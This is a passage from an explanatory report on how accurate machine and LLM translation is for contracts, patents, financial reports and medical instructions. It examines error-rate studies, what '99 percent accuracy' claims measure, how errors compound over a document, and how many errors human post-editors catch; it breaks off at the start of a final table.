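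Other complaints in the paper are about tone. ChatGPT had the parties "promise" not to disclose information, where a lawyer would write "undertake". It translated "breach of contract" with an everyday word for breaking something. An experienced reviser should correct these word choices, but readers would probably understand them. A single verdict that the human versions were better doesn't separate these problems from the ones in the table, which should worry a client much more.

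The direction of translation can also affect accuracy. Altakhaineh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ding, who compared ChatGPT with four neural machine translation systems on legal texts in English and Chinese. All five translated satisfactorily into English, but none reached an acceptable standard into Chinese. ChatGPT made more errors, and more serious ones, than the other systems. This conflicts with the Swiss results, in which the LLMs scored far above Google Translate. The two studies tested different languages, and Ding's ChatGPT was probably an older model than those in the Swiss test.

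### How does this compare with the medical evidence?

The legal evidence is much weaker. The Swiss study had a category for critical errors but reported only averages. None of the three legal studies gives an error rate that a client could apply to a contract.

These studies also provide little evidence of how often human translators make such errors. The Swiss study used the official translation as its reference, so the experts did not score it, and the Arabic study also used human translations as its benchmark. Only the Hong Kong translators rated a human version alongside the machine's, and they rated a single judgment. In Seattle, the professional translations also had many errors, and the same might be true of professional legal translations.

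A better legal study would have lawyers compare machine and professional translations of the same contracts, clause by clause, without knowing which was which, and count the clauses whose legal effect had changed. This would be expensive, because the lawyers would need to know both languages and the relevant law. Predicting harm is also harder than in medicine. A doctor can usually say whether a wrong dose would hurt a patient, but the harm from omitting the word "reasonable" from a clause depends on the governing law, the rest of the contract and whether the parties ever dispute that clause.

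The LLMs in the three studies are also at least one generation behind the leading models of late 2026, which probably make fewer of these errors.

### Patents, product instructions and financial reports

Business documents are prone to their own kinds of translation errors, but neither the three legal studies nor WMT's announced text types for 2026 cover patents, manuals or accounts. A client therefore has to infer the likely errors from those that models make in other kinds of text.

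A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from making or selling. In American patents, a claim to a device "comprising" a motor and a switch normally covers devices that also have other parts, while "consisting of" generally excludes them. Many languages have everyday verbs that could translate either phrase, so a fluent translation could make the patent much narrower than the inventor intended. Patents also contain many rare technical terms. When LLMs translated Galen's drug recipes, such terms caused the biggest drops in quality.

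Product instructions can be hard to translate accurately, even though their sentences are short and repeat the same words. The translation has to call a button by the name printed on the machine, and a model given only the manual may not have that name. As with discharge instructions, losing one "not" can reverse the meaning of a warning. Manuals also contain many labels and table cells, and Wu and colleagues found the highest hallucination rate in very short texts.

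In financial reports, the main danger is that a translation will change the value of a number. The German for "billion" is *Milliarde*, while the German word *Billion* means a trillion. A translation that turns "€4.2 billion" into "4,2 Billionen Euro" multiplies the amount by a thousand without changing a digit. Accountants often put losses in brackets, so dropping the brackets can turn a loss into a profit.

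In a survey by Crowdin, which sells translation software, one in five companies said they had had quality incidents since they started using AI translation. The figure counts companies rather than documents, and an "incident" could be anything from an embarrassing slogan to a wrong price. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

### Where the figure of 31 errors per 1,000 words comes from

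More precise-looking figures come from Intento, which sells translation automation to businesses. According to Voss, Intento's 2026 report found a median of 31 errors per 1,000 words for LLMs and 58 for older machine translation engines. Intento (2026) describes the report as a benchmark of 229 AI translation solutions in 100 languages.

The 31 is not a simple count of mistakes, because Intento weighted the errors by severity. Voss does not give the weights. With the common MQM weights of 1, 5 and 25, any of these would give 31 points in 1,000 words:

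- 31 minor errors
- 6 major errors and 1 minor one
- 1 critical error and 6 minor ones

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, give an example from a research abstract that the European Commission's system, eTranslation, translated into French. Four badly translated noun phrases, three of them major errors, added 16 points to the abstract's total. A client who reads "31 errors" as 31 separate mistakes may overestimate the number of mistakes and still not know whether any of them is critical.

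The figure is also a median, so half of the LLM solutions presumably did worse. It combines many systems and languages and is not specific to contracts or accounts. An individual client could get a much better or much worse result.

Intento's method has changed over the years. An earlier edition covered 46 engines and LLMs in 11 language pairs and judged whole texts against five business requirements (Intento, 2025). Sinitsyna explains in *It's not about the MT engine anymore* that the company had stopped scoring individual sentences. Judging whole texts should make inconsistent terms easier to catch. If the 2026 edition changed the method again, as well as the number of systems and languages, the 31 can't safely be compared with figures from earlier years.

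Intento has an incentive to highlight errors in raw output because it can sell companies a more elaborate process. This does not make the figure wrong, and the gap between LLMs and older engines agrees with the WMT and Swiss results. But clients have reason to be careful with the accompanying cost figures.

Voss reports a median price per million characters of $4.59 for LLM translation, about 2.5 times that with post-editing, and around $590 with both post-editing and quality assurance. Voss presents the post-editing and quality assurance as work by people. But at about 6,000 characters per thousand English words, translation with post-editing would cost only 7 cents per thousand words, so another model is almost certainly doing the editing. Adding quality assurance raises the price to about $3.50 per thousand words, roughly a tenth of what Belgian freelancers charged agencies for revision.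 At that price, a person could probably check only a small part of the text.

### What has gone wrong in practice?

The clearest public cases come from police work and involve older machine translation, not LLMs. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a professional interpreter's blog, includes two American court cases among its examples. Both court cases concern conversations, not documents.

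In September 2017 a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English. The trooper used Google Translate to ask whether he could search the car. The Spanish translation, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", is closer to "Can I look for the car?" or "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In June 2018 a federal court ruled that Cruz-Zamora had not clearly consented to the search and excluded the drugs as evidence.

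A Pennsylvania trooper had a similar problem in December 2018, when he and a Spanish-speaking driver passed a phone back and forth. Google Translate skipped some of the driver's answers and turned part of another into "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his car but did not use them. The trial court excluded the evidence, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2021.

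The Kansas question about the car is the more useful warning for clients because it was grammatical and nearly right, whereas anyone could see that the answer about the bear was nonsense. In both cases, the side that relied on the translation lost its evidence. A company could similarly be harmed by relying on a bad translation of a contract.

The blog also describes a mistranslated Facebook post. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. According to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original caption before the arrest.

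In February 2025 the Japanese broadcaster NHK dropped an AI subtitle service based on Google Translate after the service mistranslated the name of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan and China both claim.

None of these four cases involves a chatbot or a document from a contractor. Voss describes a much closer case from 2024, in which a hospital in the American Midwest found critical terminology errors in 47 documents for patients after its translation vendor had switched to consumer AI tools without telling anyone. The article does not name the hospital or the vendor, so it is hard to give the story much weight.

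Such errors may be more common than the small number of well-documented cases suggests. A mistranslated liability clause does no damage until something goes wrong and the parties read the clause closely, perhaps years later. If they then settle privately, the error never becomes public. In an asylum claim, an official may mistake a translation error for a change in the applicant's story. This could happen if she writes "I was arrested", the translation reads "we were arrested", and the official compares it with her interview.

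A lawsuit offers some protection against translation errors, because the other side has a reason to check the translation and may have its own translator. Companies on good terms have less reason to check a translated contract, so the first person to compare both versions line by line may be a lawyer preparing for a dispute.

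## Why might 99 percent accuracy not be enough?

If 99 percent accuracy means that 99 of every 100 sentences are right, a contract of 100 sentences will more often than not contain at least one wrong sentence. How much that matters depends on which sentence is wrong and on what the client would have received otherwise. Companies use such percentages for very different things, so a client who hears the figure from a contractor first has to find out what it measures.

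### Who claims 99 percent?

X-doc AI promises "99% accuracy for patent claims, specifications, and technical terminology" on its sales page *Highest Accuracy AI Translation for Patents and IP Documents*. A patent claim is a single sentence, often a very long one, that can contain dozens of technical terms. A system could therefore translate 99 percent of the terms correctly and still get far fewer than 99 percent of the claims right.

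The same company compares itself with traditional agencies in *Precision Medical Device Manual Translation for Global Compliance*. The "Accuracy Rate" row lists "99.98% Consistency" for X-doc AI and "Variable (Human error)" for the agencies. But a translation can be consistently wrong, as with the repeated use of "insecticide" for "antibiotic".

Lara Translate, which sells an AI translator, writes in *AI Translation for Legal and Medical Documents* that it completes 99 percent of translations in 1.2 seconds. It does not claim 99 percent accuracy, and it recommends human translation for court filings and patient safety information.

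In *Is AI Translation Accurate Enough for Business?*, the translation agency Tomedes gives a lower figure of about 96 percent accuracy across 133 languages, which would leave roughly 400 potentially wrong words in a 10,000-word document. An average over so many languages is a poor guide to the accuracy of any one of them. If ten of the languages were at 70 percent and the other 123 at about 98, the average would still be about 96, but a client who needed one of the ten would get a very poor translation.

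Studies with human judges don't support 99 percent as a general accuracy figure for medical or legal documents. The closest support comes from the Boston pilot, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, in which reviewers found none of Claude's 100 Spanish translations unacceptable. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish 99 percent from 97 percent. For most documents, 99 percent is an assumption, and a client can work out what it would imply.

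### 99 percent of what?

An accuracy of 99 percent can describe four very different translations of a 2,500-word contract with 100 sentences.

| What the 99 percent measures | What it allows in the contract |
|---|---|
| Words that are right | 25 wrong words |
| Sentences that are right | One wrong sentence on average |
| Documents without any error | No errors at all in 99 such contracts out of 100 |
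| MQM score, with the common weights | 25 minor errors, or one critical error |

The last row uses the same formula as the discharge sheet with the ibuprofen error. One critical error adds 25 penalty points, so the score is 1 − 25/2,500, or 0.99. A contract could therefore score 99 out of 100 even if its liability clause means the opposite of the original.

The 25 wrong words could all be in one sentence or in 25 different ones. If they fell at random, about 22 of the 100 sentences would contain at least one, so a translation with 99 percent of its words right could have only 78 percent of its sentences right. Tomedes' 96 percent could likewise refer to words or sentences. In a document of 10,000 words and 400 sentences, it could mean 400 wrong words or 16 wrong sentences.

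Counting words also works badly for omissions. If a translation of "the Supplier shall not assign this contract" drops the "not", every remaining word may still correctly translate something in the source text. If the source text has 2,500 words, a translation that omits only that word is 99.96 percent accurate by word count.

People often quote a study's error rate without saying whether it counts sentences, sections or whole documents. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 7 percent of the machine-translated Spanish sections but in 24 percent of the documents. Ulatus, a translation company, lists the 7 percent as the "AI error rate". A hospital administrator could easily take this for the share of patients who would receive a faulty sheet, which was 24 percent. Similarly, Lara Translate says Elaine Khoong's 2019 test of Google Translate showed error rates of 8 to 19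 percent in discharge instructions. Those are shares of the study's 647 sentences, not of its 100 sets of instructions.

### How errors add up over a document

Suppose that each sentence has a 99 percent chance of being right, and that an error in one sentence makes an error in another no more and no less likely. The chance that two sentences are both right is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. A third sentence lowers it to 0.9703. For a document of *n* sentences, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one error is:

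1 − 0.99^*n*

The table shows this chance for documents of different lengths, with two higher levels of accuracy for comparison.

| Sentences in the document | 99% of sentences right | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |

The discharge instructions in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* had five to seven sentences each. If 99 percent of sentences were translated correctly, about 94 in 100 sheets of that length would have no errors, but a 300-sentence contract would almost certainly have at least one.

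The contract of 100 sentences has one wrong sentence on average, but about 37 percent of such contracts would have none, another 37 percent would have one, 18 percent two, and 8 percent three or more. The errors aren't marked, so the client can't tell how many her contract has. Tomedes similarly points out that the client can find its 400 wrong words only by reading the whole document, which is already a human review.

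A contractor who wants 99 percent of 100-sentence contracts to be free of errors needs an error rate of about one sentence in 10,000, far lower than one in 100. This is because the chance of getting each sentence right, raised to the 100th power, must equal 0.99, so that chance has to be about 0.9999. To support a claim of such accuracy, the contractor would have to show about 30,000 sentences in a row without an error.

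Wu and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in roughly one translation in 3,000. If the same rate applied to each sentence of a contract, about 3 percent of 100-sentence contracts would contain a hallucination. Wrong terms and missing words would add to the share of contracts with errors. Newer models may well do better.

The formula also shows that some warnings are exaggerated. Ulatus cites a review in which translations from English to Spanish averaged 92.2 percent accuracy. It reads this as one wrong sentence in about 12, and concludes that a discharge set of several sentences is nearly certain to contain a wrong instruction. Even if the average is a share of sentences, the conclusion doesn't follow for short documents. Khoong's sets of instructions averaged about six and a half sentences, and at 92.2 percent accuracy, 41 percent of documents that long would have an error. That is a serious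 risk for a hospital, but the chance reaches 95 percent only at about 37 sentences.

### Does the formula match real translations?

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true of real ones. Martos and colleagues' study provides a test because it reports clinically impactful errors both by section and by document. The 34 sets of instructions had 148 sections, or 4.35 each on average. In the Spanish machine translations, 10 sections (6.8 percent) had such an error. By the formula, about 26 percent of the documents (1 − 0.932^4.35) should have had at least one. The actual figure was 8 of the 34, or 23.5 percent.

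The same calculation is possible for every language, and for the professional translations too.

| Language | Machine: formula | Machine: actual | Professional: formula | Professional: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| Simplified Chinese | 96% | 88% | 61% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 90% | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Somali | Almost 100% | 97% | 45% | 32% |

The formula's estimates are roughly right for the machine translations, but they are too high in all eight comparisons. With only 34 documents, a single document accounts for about three percentage points, so the small gaps mean little. The eight comparisons also use the same 34 source texts, so they are not independent tests. Still, there are two good reasons to expect the estimates to be too high.

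One reason is that errors cluster. The 10 faulty sections in the professional Spanish translations were in only four documents, while the machine's 10 were spread over eight. A translator who misunderstands a term will probably get it wrong each time it appears, and a tired one may make several mistakes in a row. The source text can also cause clusters. NEJM, the American medical journal, noted in a summary of Khoong's study that the English behind many of the wrong translations was inaccurate or idiosyncratic, or used abbreviations, and a doctor who writes one sentence that way has probably written others.

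Clustering makes a contract less likely to contain errors, but a contract that does contain them will tend to have more. Suppose the contract's wrong sentences always came in groups of five. The contract would then have 20 groups, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the chance of at least one error would fall from 63 to 18 percent. The average would still be one wrong sentence per contract, because every contract with errors would have at least five.

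The other reason is that documents differ in length. The Seattle instructions ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, but the calculation treats them all as average in length. If 10 percent of sections had an error, two documents of four sections each would both have a 34 percent chance of containing one. If one document had a single section and the other had seven, their chances would be 10 and 52 percent, which average 31. A long document can contain several errors but counts as only one faulty document. Very short documents may also explain the gap in Somali, where 92 percent of machine-translated sections had an impactful error but one document had none.

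The formula is probably less accurate for sentences than for sections. A section of the Seattle instructions usually held several sentences, so two adjacent bad sentences often counted as one faulty section, which removed some of the clustering before the calculation began. The 63 percent for the 100-sentence contract is therefore better read as a rough upper limit than as a forecast. For contracts of equal length, the lowest possible figure is 1 percent, which would require every sentence in the faulty contracts to be wrong.

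### Why the number of errors is a poor measure of danger

Martos and colleagues' scoring guide includes two omissions that would count equally in an error count but differ in their effect on patients. In one, a translated instruction for parents to call the on-call orthopaedic resident gave the right telephone number but left out "on-call". On the judges' scale, this has no effect on care. In the other, the translation of an English action plan kept "I do not feel good" but left out "I need to take rescue medications", an omission the guide rates as harmful to the patient.

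Expected harm is a better measure. The client multiplies how often each kind of error occurs by how much damage it would do, then adds up the results. Here is an invented example for a company's contracts.

| Error | Average number per contract | Cost of each | Expected cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward phrase that someone has to clarify | 10 | $20 | $200 |
| Lost "not" in the liability clause | 0.01 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

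The lost "not" occurs in one contract in 100, a thousand times less often than the awkward phrases, but its expected cost is five times as high. A contractor who halved the awkward phrases would save the client $100 per contract and could advertise a visibly better accuracy figure, while halving the lost negations would save $500 but hardly change the figure. A small company might also care more about lost negations than their expected cost alone would justify, if a single $100,000 loss could bankrupt it.

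An error rate alone isn't enough to estimate harm, because the share of errors that are serious varies. In Khoong's study, 8 percent of the Spanish sentences were wrong and 2 percent had the potential for significant harm, or about a quarter of the wrong ones. In Chinese, 19 percent were wrong and 8 percent had the potential for significant harm, or about two-fifths of the wrong ones.

Comparing tools by error rate alone can also be misleading, because some errors are more dangerous than others. In *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*, the older ChatGPT-3.5 mistranslated 24.2 percent of the Vietnamese sentences, and Google Translate mistranslated 10.6 percent. Google Translate was probably safer, but if a fifth of ChatGPT's errors and half of Google's had been dangerous, the two tools would have produced about the same number of dangerous sentences.

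An average accuracy can be misleading even when every wrong sentence is equally serious, because some sentences are much harder to translate than others. A contract might have 90 routine sentences, which a model translates correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and 10 difficult ones with unusual terms or stacked conditions, which it translates correctly 91 percent of the time. The average is 99 percent, but the chance of at least one error among the 10 difficult sentences is 61 percent, and those may well be the sentences the parties negotiated hardest over.

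### Human translators make errors too

The same arithmetic applies to human translators. In Seattle, the professional translations had clinically impactful errors in between 7 and 20 percent of sections, depending on the language. For 99 percent of the documents to be free of such errors, the rate would have to be about one section in 430. The professional error rates were all far higher, so a hospital that required 99 percent of documents to be free of such errors would have to reject its own vendor's work as well.

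A client should therefore compare the machine's errors with those of the human translator they would realistically use instead. Human translators did much better than the machine in Somali, but in Spanish the two had the same error rate when measured by section.

Pointing out that human translators also make mistakes is a weaker defence for a contractor who sells unchecked AI output as finished work. If the client has paid for a translation and a second person's check, the fair comparison is with a checked translation. How much a check lowers the error rate is a separate question.

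### Harmless errors and readers who ask

Most translation errors probably do no damage. In the test by Kong and colleagues, at least 90 percent of the Spanish and Chinese sentences were right, and at most 6 percent of the instruction sets had potentially harmful errors. If 10 percent of sentences were wrong and each set had six sentences, 47 percent of the sets would contain an error, according to the formula. If 6 percent of sets had potentially harmful errors, there would be nearly seven sets with only apparently harmless errors for each of those. The ratio would be lower if errors clustered in the same sets.

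Not every translation error causes a loss, so the chance of a loss from a 100-sentence contract is lower than the 63 percent chance of an error. If one error in 20 were critical, a contract would contain an average of 0.05 critical errors, which gives about a 5 percent chance of at least one. A company might accept that risk when ordering office chairs, but probably not when selling a factory.

Readers also catch some errors themselves. A parent who reads that a "test tube" must be in the right place before each feed may work out what the sentence means or ask a nurse. In another Seattle translation, parents were told to call the cardiologist about something unintelligible "on the leg(s)" instead of "limping". A worried parent could call and ask, but that would help only if someone at the other end spoke the parent's language, and the error still counted as likely to delay care under the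 scoring guide.

Readers mainly notice errors that make no sense. Parents have no reason to ask about a medicine that the action plan never mentions. Even if nonsensical and plausible errors were equally common at first, most of the remaining errors would be plausible if readers noticed and resolved nine in ten of the nonsensical ones but only one in ten of the plausible ones.

### What delay costs

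The best argument for using an imperfect translation is that a better one may arrive too late. Martos and colleagues write that hospitals can sometimes get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes, but that it more commonly takes several days, which is too long for a family taking a child home that afternoon. Kokorelias and colleagues note that human interpreters are often scarce, delayed or expensive, and cite research in which any language assistance improved patients' understanding compared with ad hoc efforts.

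Without a machine translation from the hospital, a family may get only an English sheet, or a translation that a hurried clinician makes with Google Translate and nobody records. Suppose that 15 of every 100 families with only an English sheet would get an important instruction wrong over the weekend, compared with 5 of every 100 with a machine translation. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the hospital should hand out the machine translation on Friday and send a corrected version on Monday, because waiting for 99 percent accuracy would hurt more families than it protected.

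The case for fast translation depends on the language and the tool. Nearly all of Azure's Somali translations had a clinically impactful error, and a family that trusts one of them might do worse than a family that can't read the English original and asks somebody to explain it.

The median Seattle document had 243 words, which a person checking 500 words an hour could review in about half an hour. Most of a wait of several days must therefore come from finding a translator, sending files back and forth and waiting in a queue. A hospital that had a reviewer available the same day could keep most of the speed of machine translation and still have someone read each document.

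Speed matters much less for many business documents. A company that plans to sign a contract next month can wait a day or two for a reviewer to check it.

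## How many errors does a human reviewer catch?

In recent experiments, people who checked machine translations fixed 15 to 72 percent of the errors correctly, a share known here as the catch rate. A checked machine translation can still be as good as a professional translation, partly because professional translations have errors too.

### Post-edited drafts that matched professional translations

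The best evidence for human review comes from Brewster and colleagues. Besides testing GPT-4o's raw translations of their 20 passages from a children's hospital, they had a certified translation agency produce two more versions of each passage. One linguist post-edited GPT-4o's draft, and another translated the English from scratch. The judges rated all the versions out of 5 without knowing which was which.

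In Armenian, GPT-4o's weakest language, post-editing raised the overall quality score from 2.4 to 3.9, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations. The post-edited versions also beat the professional ones in Bengali and Spanish and roughly matched them in Arabic, Chinese and Somali. Across all six languages, the judges preferred the post-edited version 46.5 percent of the time and the professional one 28.4 percent.

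Post-editing also took less than half as long on average. The table gives the average number of minutes per passage.

| Language | Post-editing | Translation from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| All six | 7.1 | 16.8 |

Armenian was the exception on time saved, because the drafts needed so much work that post-editing was less than two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

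Somali is the exception on quality. Its post-edited translations scored lower than the professional ones on adequacy and fluency, but about the same on meaning and clinical risk. GPT-4o's Somali drafts were among its worst, and the post-editors may have stopped too early, since they spent only about a third as long on their drafts as the Armenian post-editors did.

These ratings don't show how many errors the linguists caught. A linguist could have missed a reversed instruction in one of the 20 passages without changing the average much. Matching professional translators is also a modest standard, given the errors Martos and colleagues found in professional translations.

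### What happened when researchers planted critical errors

Researchers can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches only if they know where the errors are. For *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) therefore added 13 critical errors by hand to machine translations of English biomedical abstracts and social media posts. NLLB, an open neural machine translation model, had translated the texts into Italian and Dutch. The researchers hired 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main post-editing, while the others helped to prepare the material or judge the results.

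Six of the 24 post-editors, three for each language, worked on text without highlights. Together they had 78 chances to fix a planted error and did so 34 times (44 percent). The other 18 saw highlights on words that might be wrong. Some highlights came from software and some from corrections that earlier translators had made.

The table shows how often post-editors fixed some of the planted errors.

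| Planted error | Fixed without highlights | Fixed with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | 100% | 78% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 67% | 78% |
| Wrong technical term | 67% | 72% |
| Missing negation | 50% | 39% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% |
| Wrong acronym | 0% | 33% |

The missing negation turned "No significant differences were found" into a statement that there were significant differences. Three of the six people without highlights missed it. Software highlighted the error for 12 others, and only five fixed it. The groups are too small for the difference between them to mean much, but the highlights clearly didn't solve the problem. This result should trouble a hospital more than the 44 percent average, because the same error could reverse an instruction such as "Do not take ibuprofen."

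Only one of the six noticed the swapped numbers, which an automatic check for missing numbers would not catch.

Highlights raised the overall catch rate for planted errors to between 60 and 63 percent, but they did not consistently help with ordinary errors. In a sample that other translators judged, the Italian drafts had 55 major errors. Versions edited without highlights still had 19 on average, while those edited with software-generated highlights had 28 or 42, depending on the software. The Dutch drafts had 39 major errors, and the edited versions averaged 24 without highlights and 18 or 30 with them. Each average covers only three people, so differences in skill could easily explain the pattern.

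Highlights did not consistently make people faster either. Most translators who saw them said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. They were probably wrong about this for the planted errors, so a reviewer's impression of a tool isn't a reliable guide to whether it works.

The experiment may understate what professionals can do in their usual conditions, because Sarti and colleagues built a basic editing program without a glossary or spellchecker and chose texts for translators with no special training in medicine. But a client who hires a cheap generalist to translate a medical document would get much the same arrangement.

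### Does a reviewer need to know the subject?

Hospitals and companies often have bilingual employees, such as nurses, who could check a translation, possibly better than a translator would. None of the experiments tested nurses, but Minder and colleagues compared language technology researchers with a group of translators, linguists and translation students. Both groups post-edited research abstracts about language technology that DeepL, Systran and eTranslation had translated from English into French.

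In the 24 machine translations that both groups worked on, the researchers correctly fixed 255 of 353 errors, or 72 percent. The translation group correctly fixed 194 of 358, or 54 percent. Most of the gap came from errors left untouched, which made up 19 percent of the total for the researchers and 37 percent for the translation group. The translation group was particularly weak on technical terms.

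The comparison favours the researchers because Minder and colleagues encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own papers. A researcher who wrote the English abstract hardly needs to reread it to notice errors in the French. A nurse checking a doctor's instructions would know the medicine but might not know what the doctor meant.

The translation group's versions were also more faithful to the source text's content. The researchers more often left things out or translated too literally, and they introduced errors into 33 correct passages, compared with 26 for the translation group. A nurse who knows the drugs and a translator who compares every clause would probably catch different errors, which is a good reason to use both on a consent form.

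Because of new errors like these, a catch rate overstates the net reduction in errors. The translation group fixed 54 percent of the original errors, but its versions still contained 190 errors, 47 percent fewer than the drafts. The researchers' versions contained 63 percent fewer.

### Why better-sounding drafts are harder to check

LLMs can write smoother drafts than the systems in these two experiments, and smoother drafts seem to make reviewers less alert. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, had GPT-5 translate a 594-word British newspaper editorial into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation, while the other also asked for variety and natural French, with no phrases copied from English. Twelve master's students in translation, six for each version, then had 110 minutes to post-edit their version.

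| | Plain prompt | Prompt for natural French |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Errors correctly fixed | 31% | 15% |
| Errors left untouched | 49% | 71% |
| Draft errors not fully fixed, on average | 21.5 | 20.4 |

The second prompt produced seven fewer errors, but the students fixed so few of the rest that the finished texts were hardly any better. In one sentence, the natural version said that a war had shocked "public opinion", where the English had "European populations". The French reads well without "European", and three of the six students did not put it back.

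This was a small study of one text, and the students had little training in post-editing. The two people who marked the errors also thought that some of those in the natural version were more serious. The catch rates should not be applied to professionals, but the reason for the difference could well affect them too. When a translation reads naturally, reviewers have no clumsy wording to prompt them to check it against the English.

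In a 2022 study by Volkart and colleagues, cited by Scourneau and De Faria Pires, students left about half of the errors uncorrected. Students who did not have to read the source text first mostly edited the translation without comparing it with the source.

An older experiment shows that a lower catch rate doesn't always mean a worse translation. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) repeated a 2014 test after Google had replaced its statistical system with a neural one. In both tests, students of English at Japanese universities corrected machine translations of the same Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. They corrected about 77 percent of the 31 major errors in the statistical draft and 68 percent of the 10 in the neural draft. The finished translations had an average of 3.2 major errors left with the neural system,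 down from 6.9 with the statistical one.

A better model helps the client only if the drop in errors outweighs any drop in the share that reviewers catch. Google's new system made two-thirds fewer major errors, which easily made up for the students' lower catch rate. GPT-5's more natural version had only about a quarter fewer errors, so the lower catch rate cancelled almost all of the gain. The models that contractors can use in late 2026 presumably make fewer errors than GPT-5 did, but reviewers may not catch the same share of them.

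### How the draft's wording influences later corrections

Reviewers also tend to keep the machine's wording. In the GPT-5 experiment, the natural version used a wider range of words than the plain one, and this difference remained after the students had finished. Psychologists call this priming. Once a person has read one wording, others come to mind less easily. A reviewer who reads "requester" for the person who brings a lawsuit may accept it, although she would have written "claimant" if she had translated the French herself.

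The influence may persist after a second check. In *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019) studied documents that the European Commission's translation department had translated from English into German. A machine produced the first translation, a professional post-edited it, and a reviser checked the result. When the post-editor had corrected a wrong term in a sentence, the reviser was likely to correct a term in that sentence too. The same was true of mistranslations and style problems.

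Vardaro and colleagues take this as a sign that problems carry over from the machine translation into the post-edited text. For example, a post-editor might replace the worst word but keep the phrase around it. Alternatively, some sentences may be so hard that everyone who works on them makes mistakes. Either way, a sentence that someone has already corrected is a good place for the reviser to look again.

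The Commission's revisers, who are experienced professionals, did at least find these problems. *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT* (Schaeffer, 2022) compared 30 of the Commission's translators with 30 students and found that competence affected how people recognised and corrected errors. This is another reason to be careful with results from students.

### Should the reviewer know that a machine wrote the draft?

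An agency that hides its use of AI from the client may also hide it from the reviser. Weak evidence suggests that a reviser checks a translation more carefully when she thinks a colleague wrote it than when she knows it came from AI.

Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality*, describe a 2020 experiment in which Daems and Macken misled professional translators about whether a person or a machine had produced a translation. The professionals changed and improved machine translations most when they thought a person had written them. Perhaps they felt freer to rewrite, since translators who edit machine output are usually instructed to keep as much of the draft as possible.

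Li and Daems then ran a similar test with 16 Chinese master's students, who corrected English translations without a time limit and had to guess whether each came from a person or from DeepL. Scores were based on the errors a student corrected minus the new ones they introduced, with 1 meaning that they fixed everything and 0 that the text was no better than before. The averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.30, and some students scored below zero because they had made the translation worse.

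Of the eight students given the DeepL version of a news text, the one who thought a human had translated it scored 0.29, and those who recognised it as machine translation averaged 0.20. This comparison is nearly worthless because the first group contained only one student. For the human version of the same text, the four students who guessed correctly averaged 0.20, and the four who thought a machine had translated it averaged 0.04. The pattern was different again for a literary text.

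A reviser should still know whether a machine translated a draft, if only to look for the errors machines tend to make, such as invented content in a short heading. But these experiments give no reason to expect that telling her will by itself increase the share of errors she catches.

### How much does time matter?

Reviewers in ordinary jobs often have little time. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, gave ten in-house translators at an insurance company 90 minutes to check 150 segments each. That left 36 seconds per segment to read the German, compare the translation, correct it and mark certain kinds of error. Three of the translators did not finish.

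The researchers told the reviewers that a machine had translated everything, although professional translators had done half of the segments. The reviewers marked missing content about equally often in both halves. In the French text, for instance, they marked it in 5.9 percent of the human-translated segments and 5.0 percent of the machine-translated ones. Nobody knew how many errors the segments contained, so the experiment can't show what share of them the reviewers caught, or how many they missed because they were in a hurry.

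Extra time alone is clearly not enough. The students who checked GPT-5's editorial could take nearly two hours over 594 words, yet they left 49 percent of the errors in the plain version untouched and 71 percent of those in the natural one. Among the professionals in the planted-error experiment, naturally fast workers improved the translations about as much as slow ones did, but a slow worker who sped up might still miss more. None of these experiments tested this fairly by giving the same reviewers both a generous and a tight deadline. None compared pay by the word with pay by the hour either, so claims about how pay affects the catch rate still rest on reasoning about incentives and common sense.

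### What a catch rate means for a whole contract

A contract of 100 sentences, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, 0.5 percent of the sentences remain wrong, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.995^100, or 39 percent. It falls to 18 percent if the reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, and to 5 percent if the reviewer catches 95 percent. The reviewer would have to catch 99 percent of the errors for 99 out of 100 contracts to be free of them.

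The next table applies the same calculation to the catch rates from the experiments.

| Source | Who checked what | Catch rate | Chance that the contract still has an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No check | 0% | 63% |
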